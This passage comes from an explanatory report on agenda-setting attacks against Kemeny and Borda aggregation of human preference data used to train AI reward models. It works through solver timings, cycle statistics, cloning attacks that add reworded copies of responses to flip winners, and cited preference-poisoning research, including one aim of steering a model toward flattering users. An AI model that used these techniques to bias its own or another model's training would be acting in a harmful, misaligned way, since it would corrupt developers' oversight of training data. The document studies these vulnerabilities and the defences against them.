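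Before it starts searching, the solver replaces each general rule with a separate copy for every combination of candidates, positions and vote counts to which the rule could apply. Fitzsimmons and colleagues found that this could produce a prohibitively large program with only about ten candidates. They reported these five elections among those they solved:

| Candidates standing | Spares | Voters | Seconds | Can the favourite win? | Rankings to check, at most |
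|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 153 | 1.8 | No | 6,600 |
| 7 | 2 | 146 | 368 | No | 448,560 |
| 8 | 2 | 4 | 193 | Yes | 4,394,880 |
| 9 | 3 | 4 | 78 | Yes | 11,249,280 |
| 11 | 3 | 9 | 3.6 | No | 1,476,921,600 |

The last column counts the rankings in a simple search through every permitted slate. (A third of two isn't a whole number, so the rows with two spares allow for adding both.) The solver's time has little to do with the size of this search. It took a hundred times longer on the election with seven candidates and two spares than on the one with eleven and three, although the search for the second covers thousands of times as many rankings.

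The election that took 368 seconds is small enough to solve much more simply. A program could check all 448,560 rankings by looking up at most 36 pairs in each, about 16 million lookups in total, which should take well under a second. Dynamic programming needs about 41,000 steps. Much of the difficulty therefore came from the general-purpose encoding rather than the election. Fitzsimmons and colleagues presented their encoding as a starting point for better ones, and noted earlier evidence that the kind of loop it uses for saturation badly slows solvers. Some of the 101 failures may still have been hard for other reasons, because PrefLib also contains elections with hundreds of candidates.

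### Slates with hundreds of responses

A leaderboard that ranks hundreds of AI models is one large election, and a table of every group of models would be far too big. Specialised methods can still find the exact Kemeny ranking in many such cases. In *Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules*, Phung and Hamel (2025) shrink the problem before solving it.

The first step is to find pairs whose order is certain. Suppose a majority prefers A to B, but a ranking puts B higher, with some candidates in between. Moving B to just below A, or A to just above B, would gain the margin between A and B but might override other majorities involving the candidates in between. If the margin is large enough, at least one of the two moves must improve the ranking, so every Kemeny ranking has A above B. Each settled pair leaves fewer candidates that could come between other pairs, which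 helps to settle more of them.

The method then divides the candidates into blocks whose order relative to one another is known, and solves each block separately. Dynamic programming would need nearly a trillion steps for 30 candidates, but only about 300,000 if they split into three blocks of ten. Phung and Hamel solve the blocks with integer programming, which represents the order of each pair of candidates as a 0 or a 1 and rules out cycles.

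On a MacBook Air, the method solved all but four of more than 5,300 PrefLib elections within a five-minute limit on solving time. These elections all had at least 20 candidates, and simple majority comparisons couldn't fully settle any of them. For elections with between 321 and 1,080 candidates, the slowest reported group averaged about 3.5 seconds, including preparation.

These speeds change the last row of the earlier table. In the tests with 20 to 80 candidates, the average time was about 0.016 seconds in the largest group of elections and 0.28 seconds in the slowest group. At those speeds, an agenda-setter with a slate of about 30 responses could check all 20,876 possible sets of additions in between six minutes and an hour and a half, instead of six years. For a slate of about 350, checking the same number of sets at 3.5 seconds each would take 20 hours. Allowing ten additions instead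 of three would raise that to about 1,500 years. The agenda-setter's main obstacle would then be the number of possible slates, which can also be an obstacle under plurality. Computing the Kemeny winner, the step that puts the problem above NP, takes only seconds on most of these real elections.

This estimate assumes that the new slates are about as easy to solve as the PrefLib elections. Artificial elections in which voters agree on almost nothing can be harder. Phung and Hamel generated 2,400 elections with 100 candidates by starting from a true order and adding errors to each vote. Only four exceeded the time limit. All four had five voters, the fewest tested, and used the noisiest setting, where a voter has a 50.5 per cent chance of ordering two neighbouring candidates correctly.

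### When an approximate ranking is enough

*Robust large-scale approximate solutions of the constrained Kemeny aggregation ranking problem* (Phung and Hamel, 2026) offers faster methods for elections too large to solve exactly. One extends Copeland's rule and takes time proportional to the square of the number of candidates. Its ranking never has more than four times the minimum number of disagreements, but that guarantee is too weak to identify a winner. In the nine-rater election the minimum is 10, so the guarantee allows up to 40, and even the worst of the six rankings has only 17.

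Approximate methods usually do much better than their guarantees. Another of Phung and Hamel's methods divides the candidates into blocks, solves the small blocks exactly and orders the candidates within any larger block at random. The table shows how many of 100 artificial elections it ranked optimally when it exactly solved blocks of up to 16 candidates.

| Voters | 40 candidates | 50 candidates |
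|---|---|---|
| 4 | 71 | 41 |
| 5 | 37 | 26 |
| 10 | 90 | 77 |
| 15 | 90 | 83 |
| 20 | 98 | 100 |

The method did worst with five voters, but a ranking can fall short of the optimum and still have the right response on top.

If an election is too large for an agenda-setter to solve exactly even once, it is probably too large for the developer too. The developer would then have to use an approximate method, which the agenda-setter could also run.

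## Are typical large instances hard?

A long slate of responses isn't always hard to manipulate. If the majorities form no cycles, an agenda-setter can choose among a thousand responses in moments, even though nobody could try every ranking of them. How well a large Kemeny election protects against agenda-setting therefore depends on how often raters produce cycles and how much those cycles overlap.

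### When majorities never cycle

Take every response an agenda-setter could use, both the ones on the slate and the spares, and suppose that the majority preferences among them contain no cycle. If no pair ties, there is an order in which each response beats every response below it. That order overrides no majority, so it is the Kemeny ranking. Adding or removing responses doesn't change the order of the rest, so a favourite wins on a slate exactly when nothing on that slate beats it. (Ties can produce several Kemeny rankings, but the favourite still tops one of them under the same condition.)

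If the favourite is losing, some response on the slate beats it head-to-head and will still beat it whatever the agenda-setter adds, so adding responses never helps. Deleting responses always works if the agenda-setter is free to remove every response that beats the favourite. Kemeny's rule then behaves like Condorcet voting, which is immune to control by adding candidates but vulnerable to control by deleting them. To plan the attack, the agenda-setter only has to compare the favourite with each response on the slate.

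Cycles may involve only some of the responses. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that if no pair ties, any set of responses divides in exactly one way into ordered blocks. Every response in a higher block beats every response in a lower one, and each block is a single response or a group linked by a cycle. A Kemeny ranking keeps the blocks in order for the same reason it puts a Condorcet winner first.

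The agenda-setter can use this to narrow the search. Computing the blocks for the slate and the spares together takes time proportional to the cube of the number of responses. If anything on the slate is in a higher block than the favourite, adding spares can't make the favourite win. Otherwise, only spares from the favourite's block need considering, since spares from higher blocks would beat the favourite and spares from lower blocks can't affect which response comes first. If the favourite's block contains eight responses, the search is small even when there are a thousand responses overall.

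None of this covers the choice of raters, because removing a rater changes the majorities. But some patterns of opinion make that choice easy too. Suppose the responses lie along a line from blunt to diplomatic, and raters' preferences follow the same pattern as in the earlier example of tax rates. An odd number of such raters can't produce a cycle, and the Kemeny winner is the response that the median rater likes best. An agenda-setter choosing raters only has to count how many prefer a blunter response than its favourite and how many prefer a more diplomatic one. Faliszewski and colleagues report in their survey that many control problems that are NP-hard in general have fast algorithms when voters fit this pattern.

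### Cycles when raters vote at random

Three raters can rank three responses in 216 ways, and 12 of these produce a cycle, so random rankings have a 1 in 18 chance of cycling. If we divide a longer list into k separate groups of three and every ranking is equally likely, the groups are independent, and the chance that none of them cycles is (17/18)^k. This quickly becomes small as the number of groups grows, and the chance that the whole list has no cycles is even lower because cycles can also run between groups.

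| Responses | Chance of at least one cycle | Three-response cycles, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.6% | 0.06 |
| 9 | at least 16% | 4.7 |
| 57 | at least 66% | 1,626 |
| 300 | at least 99.7% | 247,506 |

The third row matches the earlier example of a slate of seven with 50 spares. For an agenda-setter, the relevant number is the size of the whole pool, which can be much larger than any slate the raters see.

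Liu and colleagues prove a more general version. In their model, which they call the Luce model, every response has a positive weight. A rater picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then a second choice from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. Equal weights make every ranking equally likely, an assumption that voting theorists call impartial culture. With $n$ responses and at least three labelers (their word for raters), the probability of a cycle is at least

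$$1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n}$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants. If the weights differ, the constants depend on the number of labelers, $m$, and on how far apart the weights can be.

A cycle among weak responses doesn't matter to an agenda-setter if one response beats all the others. But Liu and colleagues also show that such a response becomes rare. Apart from logarithmic factors, the probability that there is a Condorcet winner shrinks in proportion to

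$$n^{\,1 - m/\lceil m/2 \rceil}$$

where $\lceil m/2 \rceil$ is half the number of labelers, rounded up. With three labelers the exponent is −1/2, so quadrupling the number of responses halves the chance. With nine it is −4/5, and multiplying the number of responses by about 2.4 does the same. The chance still tends to zero if some labelers, fewer than half, have any preferences at all.

Some of the model's assumptions make cycles more likely than they may be in practice. The model keeps the weights within fixed limits, so adding responses always adds serious rivals. Adding responses that nobody likes wouldn't have the same effect. Differences in quality also make cycles less common. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, a rater prefers the best response to the worst 80 per cent of the time, and the chance that three raters produce a cycle is 2.5 per cent, compared with 5.6 per cent when the weights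 are equal.

The second assumption is that all labelers share the same weights, so they differ only by chance. The third is that their number stays fixed while the number of responses grows. Suppose one response has twice the weight of another. A majority of three labelers prefers the heavier one 74 per cent of the time, but a majority of 101 does so more than 99.9 per cent of the time. With enough labelers, majorities rank the responses by weight and cycles disappear, unless the weights are equal. Many of the cycles in this model therefore arise by chance because the panel is small, and most AI developers have small panels.

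The majority preferences of a large group can also form a cycle because people want different things. Liu and colleagues sampled ways a population could divide among the six possible rankings of three responses, and about 6 per cent of these divisions produced a cycle.

### Cycles in real judgements

A model that judges responses can contradict itself without any disagreement between raters. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested two OpenAI models from 2023 as judges of answers to the instructions in AlpacaEval. Each judge compared answers from three models in pairs, with each pair shown in both orders to reduce position bias. GPT-4-Turbo gave inconsistent verdicts on about 4 per cent of instructions when the three models were far apart in quality, and about 8 per cent when they were close. GPT-3.5-Turbo did so on 21 to 23 per cent, barely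 better than tossing a coin for each pair, which would produce a cycle 25 per cent of the time.

A group of eight responses contains 56 sets of three. At GPT-4-Turbo's rates, such a group would contain between two and five cycles on average. The higher figure may be more realistic for training, because all eight responses usually come from the same model and are likely to be similar in quality. Newer judges may be more consistent, though.

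Cycles can also disappear when a developer averages results over many prompts. Xu and colleagues found none when they compared 20 models by their average results across all the instructions. An agenda-setter who wants to rig a leaderboard may therefore have no cycles to exploit, even though there are many on individual prompts.

*Beyond Arrow* (2026) found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects in a general-knowledge test for language models. The voters were measurements, such as accuracy, running time and length of output, and the candidates were the language models that took the test. A subject counted as cyclic if any three of six measurements produced a cycle among any three models. This criterion is easy to meet, and accuracy and speed often conflict, so the result is a poor guide to how often people's preferences cycle.

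Nobody appears to have published how often cycles occur when human raters judge responses to the same prompt. Measuring this would require several people to judge every pair of responses, but many feedback datasets have only one judgement per pair. The closest evidence comes from the real elections that Phung and Hamel's solver ranked so quickly. All of them contained cycles or ties, and an election with cycles can still be easy to rank.

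### Adding noise to the worst case

Some worst-case instances become easy after a small random change. Computer scientists test for this with smoothed analysis, which calculates an algorithm's expected running time after small random changes to the hardest instance an adversary can design. It explained why the simplex method, a standard way of solving optimisation problems, is fast in practice even though it takes exponential time on some instances.

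*The Smoothed Complexity of Computing Kemeny and Slater Rankings* (Xia and Zheng, 2020) applies smoothed analysis to Kemeny's rule. In one of the noise models it covers, the Mallows model, the adversary chooses a central ranking for each rater. The rater submits any given ranking with probability proportional to $\varphi^d$, where $d$ is its Kendall tau distance from the central ranking and $\varphi$ is between 0 and 1. With three responses and $\varphi$ at 0.5, the rater submits the central ranking 38 per cent of the time and its exact reverse 5 per cent of the time. As $\varphi$ approaches 1, all rankings become equally likely.

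They proved that this noise doesn't make Kemeny rankings easy to compute. If some method for computing them had an expected running time that grew no faster than a fixed power of the election's size, whatever the adversary did, NP would equal RP. RP is the class of yes-or-no problems that have a fast randomised method that never wrongly answers yes and correctly answers yes at least half the time when it should. Most theorists believe NP contains problems that are not in RP. The theorem covers many other noise models, provided the adversary can swap the names of the responses and at least one of the available distributions has a slight cyclic tendency.

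The proof starts from the NP-hard problem of deciding whether removing a given number of arrows can break every cycle in a network of points, where each point has as many arrows coming in as going out. The adversary chooses the raters' distributions so that their average majority margins reproduce the arrows. Every response then has the same average Borda score, so only the cycles determine the ranking. The noise disturbs the margins, but the proof uses enough raters for the noise to average out.

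The theorem has limited bearing on AI training because its elections have so many raters. Under the Mallows model, the number of raters grows as the eleventh power of the number of responses, so an election with 100 responses has about 10²² raters. With that many raters, the noise averages out and doesn't make the elections easier. With a panel of nine, chance would alter the margins much more, and the theorem doesn't rule out a method that is usually fast for panels of that size.

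Xia and Zheng also proved that Kemeny rankings are easy to find, with high probability, when raters largely agree. They used the method by Betzler and colleagues whose running time depends on the average distance between two raters' rankings. Each additional pair of responses on which two raters typically disagree multiplies the upper bound on its running time by 16, so ten such pairs multiply it by about a trillion. For a slate of 100 responses, the bound is therefore useful only if two raters typically disagree on a handful of the 4,950 pairs. The theorems do not cover moderate disagreement with a moderate number of raters, which is probably the usual situation in AI training.

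The 2020 theorem is about computing a whole ranking. In *Beyond the Worst Case*, Xia and Zheng (2022) study the easier task of deciding whether any ranking has at most a given number of disagreements with the votes. In their model, each rater submits a ranking chosen by an adversary with some fixed probability, and otherwise votes at random. The task stays hard for Kemeny's rule even when almost all the votes are random, whereas the corresponding task for Dodgson's rule becomes easy. Faliszewski and colleagues similarly describe how simple methods almost always find the Dodgson winner if the votes are random and the number of voters is more than quadratic in the number of candidates. The winner problems for the two rules are equally hard in the worst case, so their worst-case complexity class doesn't predict how hard typical elections are.

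These theorems are about computing a ranking or its score, and neither paper considers an agenda-setter. A developer who wants protection needs elections in which the winner is easy to compute but a successful attack is hard to plan. Proving that the winner is hard to compute, even in noisy elections, doesn't show that elections with both properties exist.

### How often lying works

Researchers have studied typical cases of manipulation much more than typical cases of control. According to Faliszewski and colleagues, Conitzer and Sandholm showed in 2006 that if most elections under a given rule and distribution meet certain conditions, a fast algorithm can correctly tell, for at least those elections, whether manipulation is possible.

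In 2007, Procaccia and Rosenschein tried to rule out that such methods succeed only because most elections are easy. They defined "junta" distributions, which concentrate on the hard instances. For rules that award points by position, such as Borda, a simple greedy procedure still rarely fails to find a successful manipulation on these distributions. They argued that a method that works on these elections should also work on more ordinary ones.

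*On Approximating Optimal Weighted Lobbying* disputes both their definition and their description of the result. It constructs a distribution over instances of satisfiability, a standard NP-complete problem about logical formulas, that meets the core conditions, which suggests that the conditions are too weak to identify hard instances. It also points out that a method can usually be right without being fast on average. For example, a method that takes 30,000 years on one election in a million and a second on each of the others averages about 11 days per election. The slow average matters in complexity theory, but hardly at all to an agenda-setter with thousands of prompts, who can set a time limit and move on to the next prompt.

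Other researchers showed that a voter may not need an algorithm to manipulate an election. *Where are the really hard manipulation problems?* (2009), by Toby Walsh, reports a proof by Friedgut, Kalai and Nisan for rules that treat three candidates alike and are far from dictatorial. Under any such rule, a random insincere ballot from at least one voter succeeds with probability at least proportional to one over the number of voters. Xia and Conitzer reached the same rate under different assumptions for single transferable vote with three or more candidates, for points-based rules with four or more, and for Copeland's rule with five or more.

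Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, removed the restrictions on the number of candidates and the requirement that a rule treat them alike. They proved that, under any rule that is not close to one of the few rules safe from manipulation, a random set of votes gives some voter a reason to lie with non-negligible probability. As the election grows, this probability shrinks no faster than one over some fixed power of the number of voters and candidates. The result covers Kemeny's rule with a fixed way of breaking ties. The probability could still be small, but even if it were one in a thousand, a developer who holds an election for each of 33,000 prompts would create about 33 such opportunities on average.

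Walsh's own experiments tested the veto rule, under which each voter votes against one candidate. In many NP-complete problems, the hardest instances cluster where the chance of a solution drops suddenly from nearly one to nearly zero. Under the veto rule, by contrast, the chance that a group of manipulators succeeds changes smoothly as the group grows, and Walsh found hard cases only in closely balanced elections with highly correlated votes. But Coleman and Teague found that a simple greedy method couldn't manipulate most of the random elections they tried.

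These results carry over only partly to Kemeny control. A liar can submit any ballot, but an agenda-setter has to work with the raters' honest preferences. The greedy procedures rely on points that are easy to add up, which Kemeny's rule doesn't have. Trying random ballots or slates is practical only if someone can quickly compute the winner. Mossel and Rácz's theorem covers how often a useful lie exists under Kemeny's rule, but it doesn't show how to find one or whether a useful change to the slate exists.

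### Experiments on control

Rothe and Schend (2012), in *Control Complexity in Bucklin, Fallback, and Plurality Voting*, ran the first experiments on NP-hard control problems. They tested plurality and two rules that add lower-ranked choices to the count, one rank at a time, until some candidate has a majority. The elections had 4 to 128 candidates and 4 to 128 voters, with 500 elections of each size. The program tried the most promising changes first and stopped after ten minutes.

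In one set of elections, every ranking was equally likely. In the other, there were two camps, and each voter was equally likely to vote with the first, vote with the second, or vote differently from both. The table shows the lowest and highest success rates across the different sizes of plurality election, and the overall share of elections in which the program ran out of time.

| Chair's plan | Random votes: success | Random votes: out of time | Two camps: success | Two camps: out of time |
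|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add candidates to elect a favourite | 0–20% | 50% | 0–3% | 34% |
| Delete candidates to elect a favourite | 5–66% | 37% | 22–40% | 35% |
| Add candidates to block an opponent | 70–99% | 7% | 47–60% | 25% |

Adding candidates rarely got a favourite elected. Rothe and Schend explain that new candidates can only push the favourite down the ballots, so the favourite wins only if its rivals lose even more support. Blocking an opponent, which is often all an agenda-setter in AI training needs, worked most of the time.

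The program's failures don't prove that the elections were hard. In fallback elections with random votes and 32 voters, it settled all 500 elections with 16 candidates and found a successful addition in 52 of them. With 32 candidates, it ran out of time on 487. Rothe and Schend suspect that most of the unsettled elections had no solution, since the program takes longest when it must rule out every possibility. They saw no sign of the sudden transition that marks the hardest problems, and concluded that chairs can often control elections in practice despite NP-hardness.

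They also suggest that the reason is the intricate structure of the elections in hardness proofs, which random votes are unlikely to produce. For example, in the election that the Kemeny proof builds from its three-bracket formula, all 703 pairs either tie or have a margin of two votes. If the 174 voters had voted at random, any given pair would be that close about 18 per cent of the time, but the proof requires all 703 to be that close at once and to form exactly the right cycles.

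We can't infer what happens under Kemeny's rule from experiments on plurality, though. A new candidate changes a plurality result by taking first places from the others, whereas a new response changes a Kemeny result by completing a cycle. Agenda-setting could therefore succeed at very different rates under the two rules, and checking a slate takes longer under Kemeny's.

### What is known about typical Kemeny control

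Apparently no one has proved whether Kemeny control is usually easy or usually hard. The proofs by Fitzsimmons and colleagues concern the worst case, and their experiment mainly tested one solver. In 2010, Faliszewski and colleagues wrote that it would be extremely interesting to prove that controlling an important voting rule is hard on average for some natural distribution of votes, and this problem is still open for Kemeny's rule.

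In the smallest case, three raters rank all the responses at random, only P and Q are on the slate, Q is winning, and an agenda-setter who favours P may add one spare response. If all three raters prefer Q, no spare can help, because a cycle would need at least one rater who prefers P. If only two prefer Q, a spare helps when the rater who prefers P ranks it between P and Q, one of Q's supporters ranks it below both, and the other ranks it above both. The three responses then form a cycle in which every margin is one vote, so P ties for first place.

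The two possibilities together give each spare a one in 18 chance of working. A pool of 50 would contain nearly three useful spares on average, and the agenda-setter could find them by checking the spares one at a time. If the raters agreed more than chance would predict, the pool would usually contain fewer useful spares.

Larger cases are harder to assess because spare candidates that are useless alone may work together. The chain of four points in the hardness proof shows how one additional candidate can change the effect of cycles elsewhere in the election. Showing that such combinations protect typical elections would require a realistic distribution of votes for which the Kemeny winner is usually easy to compute but a successful set of additions is usually hard to find, and nobody appears to have found one.

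## Can an attacker succeed without solving the hard problem?

An agenda-setter can sometimes overturn a Kemeny election by adding a lightly reworded copy of a response already on the slate. This takes no search, because raters will treat the copy much as they treat the original. The hardness proof concerns a stricter task than a real agenda-setter faces, so it doesn't rule out shortcuts like this.

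The formal problem covers one election and fixes the pool of spare responses in advance. In practice, an attacker with a language model can write new responses for the purpose, so they don't have to rely on spares that only work in particular combinations.

Attackers also never need to confirm that an attack is impossible, whereas a method that solves the formal problem must recognise when every possible addition fails. An agenda-setter can try a few promising additions and give up if none works, much as colluding raters can submit the ranking they want without knowing whether it will win.

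An attacker who fails on one prompt can move on to thousands of others. In the earlier example of three raters who rank responses at random, one spare had a 1 in 18 chance of lifting a losing response into a tie for first place. An attacker who added one random spare to each of 10,000 such prompts would succeed on about 556 of them without calculating anything. Real raters agree more often than chance, so the true number would probably be lower. But an agenda-setter who wants a model to flatter its users has little reason to care which prompts the attack works on.

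### Copying a response on the slate

Voting theorists call candidates clones if every voter ranks them next to one another. Suppose 13 raters judge P, Q and R. Five rank them P, R, Q, four rank them R, Q, P, and four rank them Q, P, R. P beats R by 9 to 4, R beats Q by 9 to 4, and Q beats P by 8 to 5. P wins the Kemeny election because the ranking P, R, Q has 16 pairwise disagreements with the raters, while the best ranking that puts Q or R first has 18.

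An agenda-setter who favours Q now adds a near-copy of P, perhaps with one adjective changed, and every rater ranks it next to P. The table shows the result of copying each response. Its rankings keep the two copies together, and its totals leave out the comparison between them because it would add the same number to every total.

| Response copied | P, R, Q | R, Q, P | Q, P, R | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
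| None | 16 | 18 | 18 | P |
| P | 28 | 32 | 27 | Q |
| Q | 28 | 27 | 32 | R |
| R | 24 | 31 | 31 | P |

The agenda-setter can make any of the three responses win by choosing which one to copy. In the original election, Q's three-vote lead over P is the smallest majority, so Kemeny voting overrides it and P wins. After a copy of P is added, Q leads each version of P by three votes, so ranking both above Q would override a total margin of six. Overriding R's five-vote lead over Q now gives a smaller total, so Q wins.

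With enough copies, this works on any cycle of three responses. In the nine-rater election, Q leads P by one vote and R leads Q by five, so an attacker would have to add five copies of P to make Q win outright. If there is a Condorcet winner, though, copying can't make a different response win, because exact copies of its rivals also lose to it.

*Cloning in Elections* (2014) treats copying candidates as a campaign tactic in its own right, and notes that this has much more predictable effects than adding other candidates. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (2025) notes that clones are easier to introduce when the candidates are abstract. A language model can reword a paragraph in a few seconds, whereas a political party has to find a person willing to stand.

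The agenda-setter does need to know which rule the developer uses. According to *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022), clones make a candidate more likely to win under the Borda count and less likely under plurality. In the 13-rater election, P leads Q by 14 Borda points to 12. If every rater ranks a copy of P just below P, the lead grows to seven points (27 to 20). If seven raters prefer P to the copy and six prefer the copy, the lead shrinks to one point (21 to 20). Under Kemeny's rule, Q wins in both cases.

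### What copies do to a reward model

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, studied the effect of near-copies on reward learning. They represent each response as a point in space, so that similar texts lie close together, and assume that raters value nearby responses almost equally. Let $r$ be the scores that a training method learns from one slate, and $r'$ the scores it learns after the slate gains a copy $x'$ of the response $x$. The method is robust to approximate clones if, for any tolerance $\delta$, every copy that is close enough to its original satisfies

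$$|r'(x)-r'(x')| \le \delta \quad \text{and} \quad |r(y)-r'(y)| \le \delta$$

for every response $y$ on the original slate. In words, the copy and the original must get nearly the same score, and adding the copy must barely change the existing scores. The traditional requirement in voting theory is weaker, because it protects only the winner. The definition also assumes that the data match the population's preferences on every pair, so a method doesn't fail just because the developer collected too few comparisons.

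Standard reward learning fails this test. The proof uses a population in which 40 per cent of raters rank the responses A, B, C, 30 per cent rank them C, A, B, and 30 per cent rank them B, C, A. Their choices are slightly random, so a rater picks their first choice over their second 91 per cent of the time and over their third 99 per cent. Each response's Borda total is the sum of its vote shares against every response, with its share against itself counted as one half.

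| Response | Share against A | Share against B | Share against C | Borda total | Total after copying C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 1.59 | 2.04 |
| B | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 1.41 | 1.91 |

Copying C makes B win instead of A. B usually beats C, so the second C adds 0.64 to B's total but only 0.45 to A's. The fitted scores follow the Borda order, so the reward model also scores B highest, even though an exact copy adds no information about what raters want. Under exact Kemeny voting in this population, A would still win after one copy of C, but B would win after two.

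Procaccia and colleagues then tested the idea on text. They used OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini to write short descriptions of Paris that focused on romance, art or food, and to simulate the raters. The raters' tastes followed the pattern in the proof. Forty per cent really liked romance, were mildly interested in art and were very uninterested in food. Another 30 per cent preferred food, then romance, then art, and the rest preferred art, then food, then romance.

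They built two datasets of 1,000 comparisons each. For the first, they drew the topics of the two descriptions in each comparison at random from romance, art and food. For the second, they added restaurants as a fourth topic, which raised the share of descriptions about eating from a third to a half. They trained small neural networks on each dataset and averaged the scores over 20 runs. Adding restaurants changed the topic with the highest average score from romance to art.

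The study by Procaccia and colleagues shows that the effect can survive when the copies share a subject but not their wording. However, no people took part, and the prompts told the model which topic to emphasise. The researchers caution that ordinary answers to "Describe Paris" may not fall into such distinct groups, and that their study doesn't show how common clones are in practice.

### Giving copies less weight

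Their remedy gives a response less weight if others lie close to it. Each possible response is a point in a space, and the weight of a response on the slate is the share of the space that is closer to it than to any of the others. In their illustration, the space is a square with responses at three corners, and the copy lies close to one of them.

| Position of the response | Weight before | Weight after |
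|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9, 1), the copy | – | 0.395 |

The copy takes most of its weight from the original, and the other two weights change only a little. During training, the developer multiplies each comparison's loss by the weights of both responses. In the proof's example, if C and its copy split C's old weight, A wins again.

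Procaccia and colleagues proved that this weighted method is robust to approximate clones. Adding a copy can change the scores by at most an amount proportional to the square root of its distance from the original. In the Paris experiment, the average score for each topic stayed roughly the same when they added restaurants.

Halpern and colleagues point out that the guarantee holds only for the developer's chosen way of turning text into points, the distance used to measure similarity between them, and the space of possible responses. The Paris experiment first used a cube as this space, and many points in the cube may not correspond to any reasonable answer. The method was also robust in a second version, where the space stayed closer to the descriptions in the data.

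An agenda-setter who knows how the developer measures similarity could look for two responses that raters treat alike but that are far apart by that measure. The method also gives extra weight by design to responses unlike any others on the slate, so a strange answer might count for more than a typical one.

### An addition that copies nothing

Adding an option can change a reward model's preferences even if it resembles nothing already on the slate. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people choosing a colour. Blue beats red by three votes to two. When green is added, the two who prefer red rank green second, above blue, while the other three rank green last.

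Blue still beats each of the other colours by 3 to 2, but red now leads blue by 7 Borda points to 6. Response S had the same effect in the earlier Borda election.

They tested this by training Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, on 2,048 simulated comparisons for a prompt that asks for a favourite colour. Blue had a one-vote majority over red. With only those two colours in the data, standard RLHF produced a model that almost never answered red. With green included, it answered red almost every time.

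Kemeny's rule would have kept blue in first place, because blue is the Condorcet winner on both slates. The weighted method wouldn't have helped if the three colours had equal weights, since it then gives the same result as standard training.

### What the agenda-setter has to know

The hardness results assume the agenda-setter knows the raters' preferences. A real agenda-setter has to learn or guess them, but copying a response requires less of this information. The earlier search through 57 responses needed the margins on 1,596 pairs, while copying a response on a slate of three needs only the three margins among the original responses. A developer who has finished a round of comparisons may already have those.

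The agenda-setter needs to know those margins accurately. If one of the four raters thought to rank the responses Q, P, R actually prefers P to Q, then Q leads P by one vote instead of three, and adding one copy of P no longer makes Q win, though adding five still would. Extra copies of P never hurt Q under Kemeny's rule, so an uncertain agenda-setter could add several, but someone might notice six versions of the same answer.

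A single reward model can't fill the gaps. It gives each response one score, which, as Halpern and colleagues explain, forces the responses into a consistent order, so the scores can't show a cycle. The scores don't help with planning a Borda attack either. If the model scores Q above P, it also predicts that Q would get a larger vote share than P against any third response, so it predicts that every addition would increase Q's Borda lead. The model therefore mispredicts the raters' votes on any addition that helps P.

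An agenda-setter could get around this by training a separate reward model for each group of raters with similar tastes. Each group's preferences can be consistent even when the groups' combined preferences form a cycle, as they did for the three groups in the Paris experiment.

A model that compares responses directly is more useful to an agenda-setter, because its judgments can form cycles. If the developer relies on a model judge, an agenda-setter with access to the same judge can ask it about any pair. If the raters are people, the judge only predicts their choices, and some of the cycles will come from the judge's own inconsistency. The Paris experiment described each simulated rater's tastes in a sentence, but didn't test whether real people with those tastes would make the same choices.

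An attacker who can alter recorded preferences has less need to predict them. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) show in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* that changing some of the labels in a dataset can steer training towards a chosen result, although deciding whether such an attack is possible is NP-hard in general.

### What limits these attacks

Copying works only for an attacker who can put responses in front of raters. A contributor to a public dataset may have no say in which responses raters see together. The developer can also merge exact duplicates before training, although near-copies are harder to catch.

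An outsider may need to contribute a lot of data. Yang and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Nika and colleagues that an attacker must add a number of poisoned comparisons proportional to the size of the original dataset. That result applies to attackers who also choose the verdicts. An agenda-setter who leaves the verdicts to honest raters controls less of each comparison, so may need to add even more.

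If one rater compares two responses to each prompt, exact Kemeny voting has no larger set of responses whose ranking a copy could change. Such sparse data protects standard reward learning less, because a reward model gives similar responses similar scores even if raters never compared them. In the Paris experiment, each description appeared in only one comparison, but adding restaurants still changed which topic ranked first.

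A reward model also has to generalise across prompts. One rigged slate among 33,000 will have little influence if the model learns something different from the other prompts, so an agenda-setter would have to rig many slates in the same direction. The resulting bias might then spread to prompts that nobody rigged. The Paris and colour experiments each used a single question, so they cannot show how strong either effect is.

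Real slates may also give an attacker fewer opportunities than constructed examples. In *Independence of Approximate Clones*, Delemazure (2026) analysed 2,581 slates that Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues had collected to train an AI mediator for group discussions. On each slate, five people ranked four statements that a language model had written to represent the group's opinions. All five people ranked some pair of statements next to each other on 36.5 per cent of the slates, compared with 17.3 per cent for random rankings. Such pairs, called clones, are therefore common when a language model writes the candidates.

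Delemazure then removed losing statements one at a time. Under Borda, removing a single loser could change the result on 22 per cent of the slates, or about 570, if only by making or breaking a tie. Under ranked pairs, the rule that resembles the greedy version of Kemeny, the figure was only 5 per cent. He didn't test exact Kemeny voting. The slates were small and nobody had tried to rig them, so these figures cover only openings that arose by accident. An agenda-setter could create more by writing responses designed to change the result.

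### Deliberate cloning in practice

People have used clones in political elections. A later revision of *The Schulze Method of Voting* (2018) describes the 2021 election to the Legislative Assembly of Saint Petersburg, where three similar-looking candidates called Boris Vishnevsky appeared on the same ballot. The original candidate received 11,062 votes and the other two received 608 and 510, too few to affect the result. The paper also lists a 2020 Florida State Senate race as a case where cloning succeeded.

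For AI feedback, the evidence comes from experiments. Procaccia and colleagues name adversarial manipulation as one reason preference data may be unbalanced, but neither they nor Maura-Rivero and colleagues report an example. A real case could be hard to recognise because the extra responses might look like ordinary output. Halpern and colleagues explain that language models tend to give the same few answers in many wordings, so a slate can fill with near-copies even if nobody is trying to rig it.

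## What other defences against agenda-setting are there?

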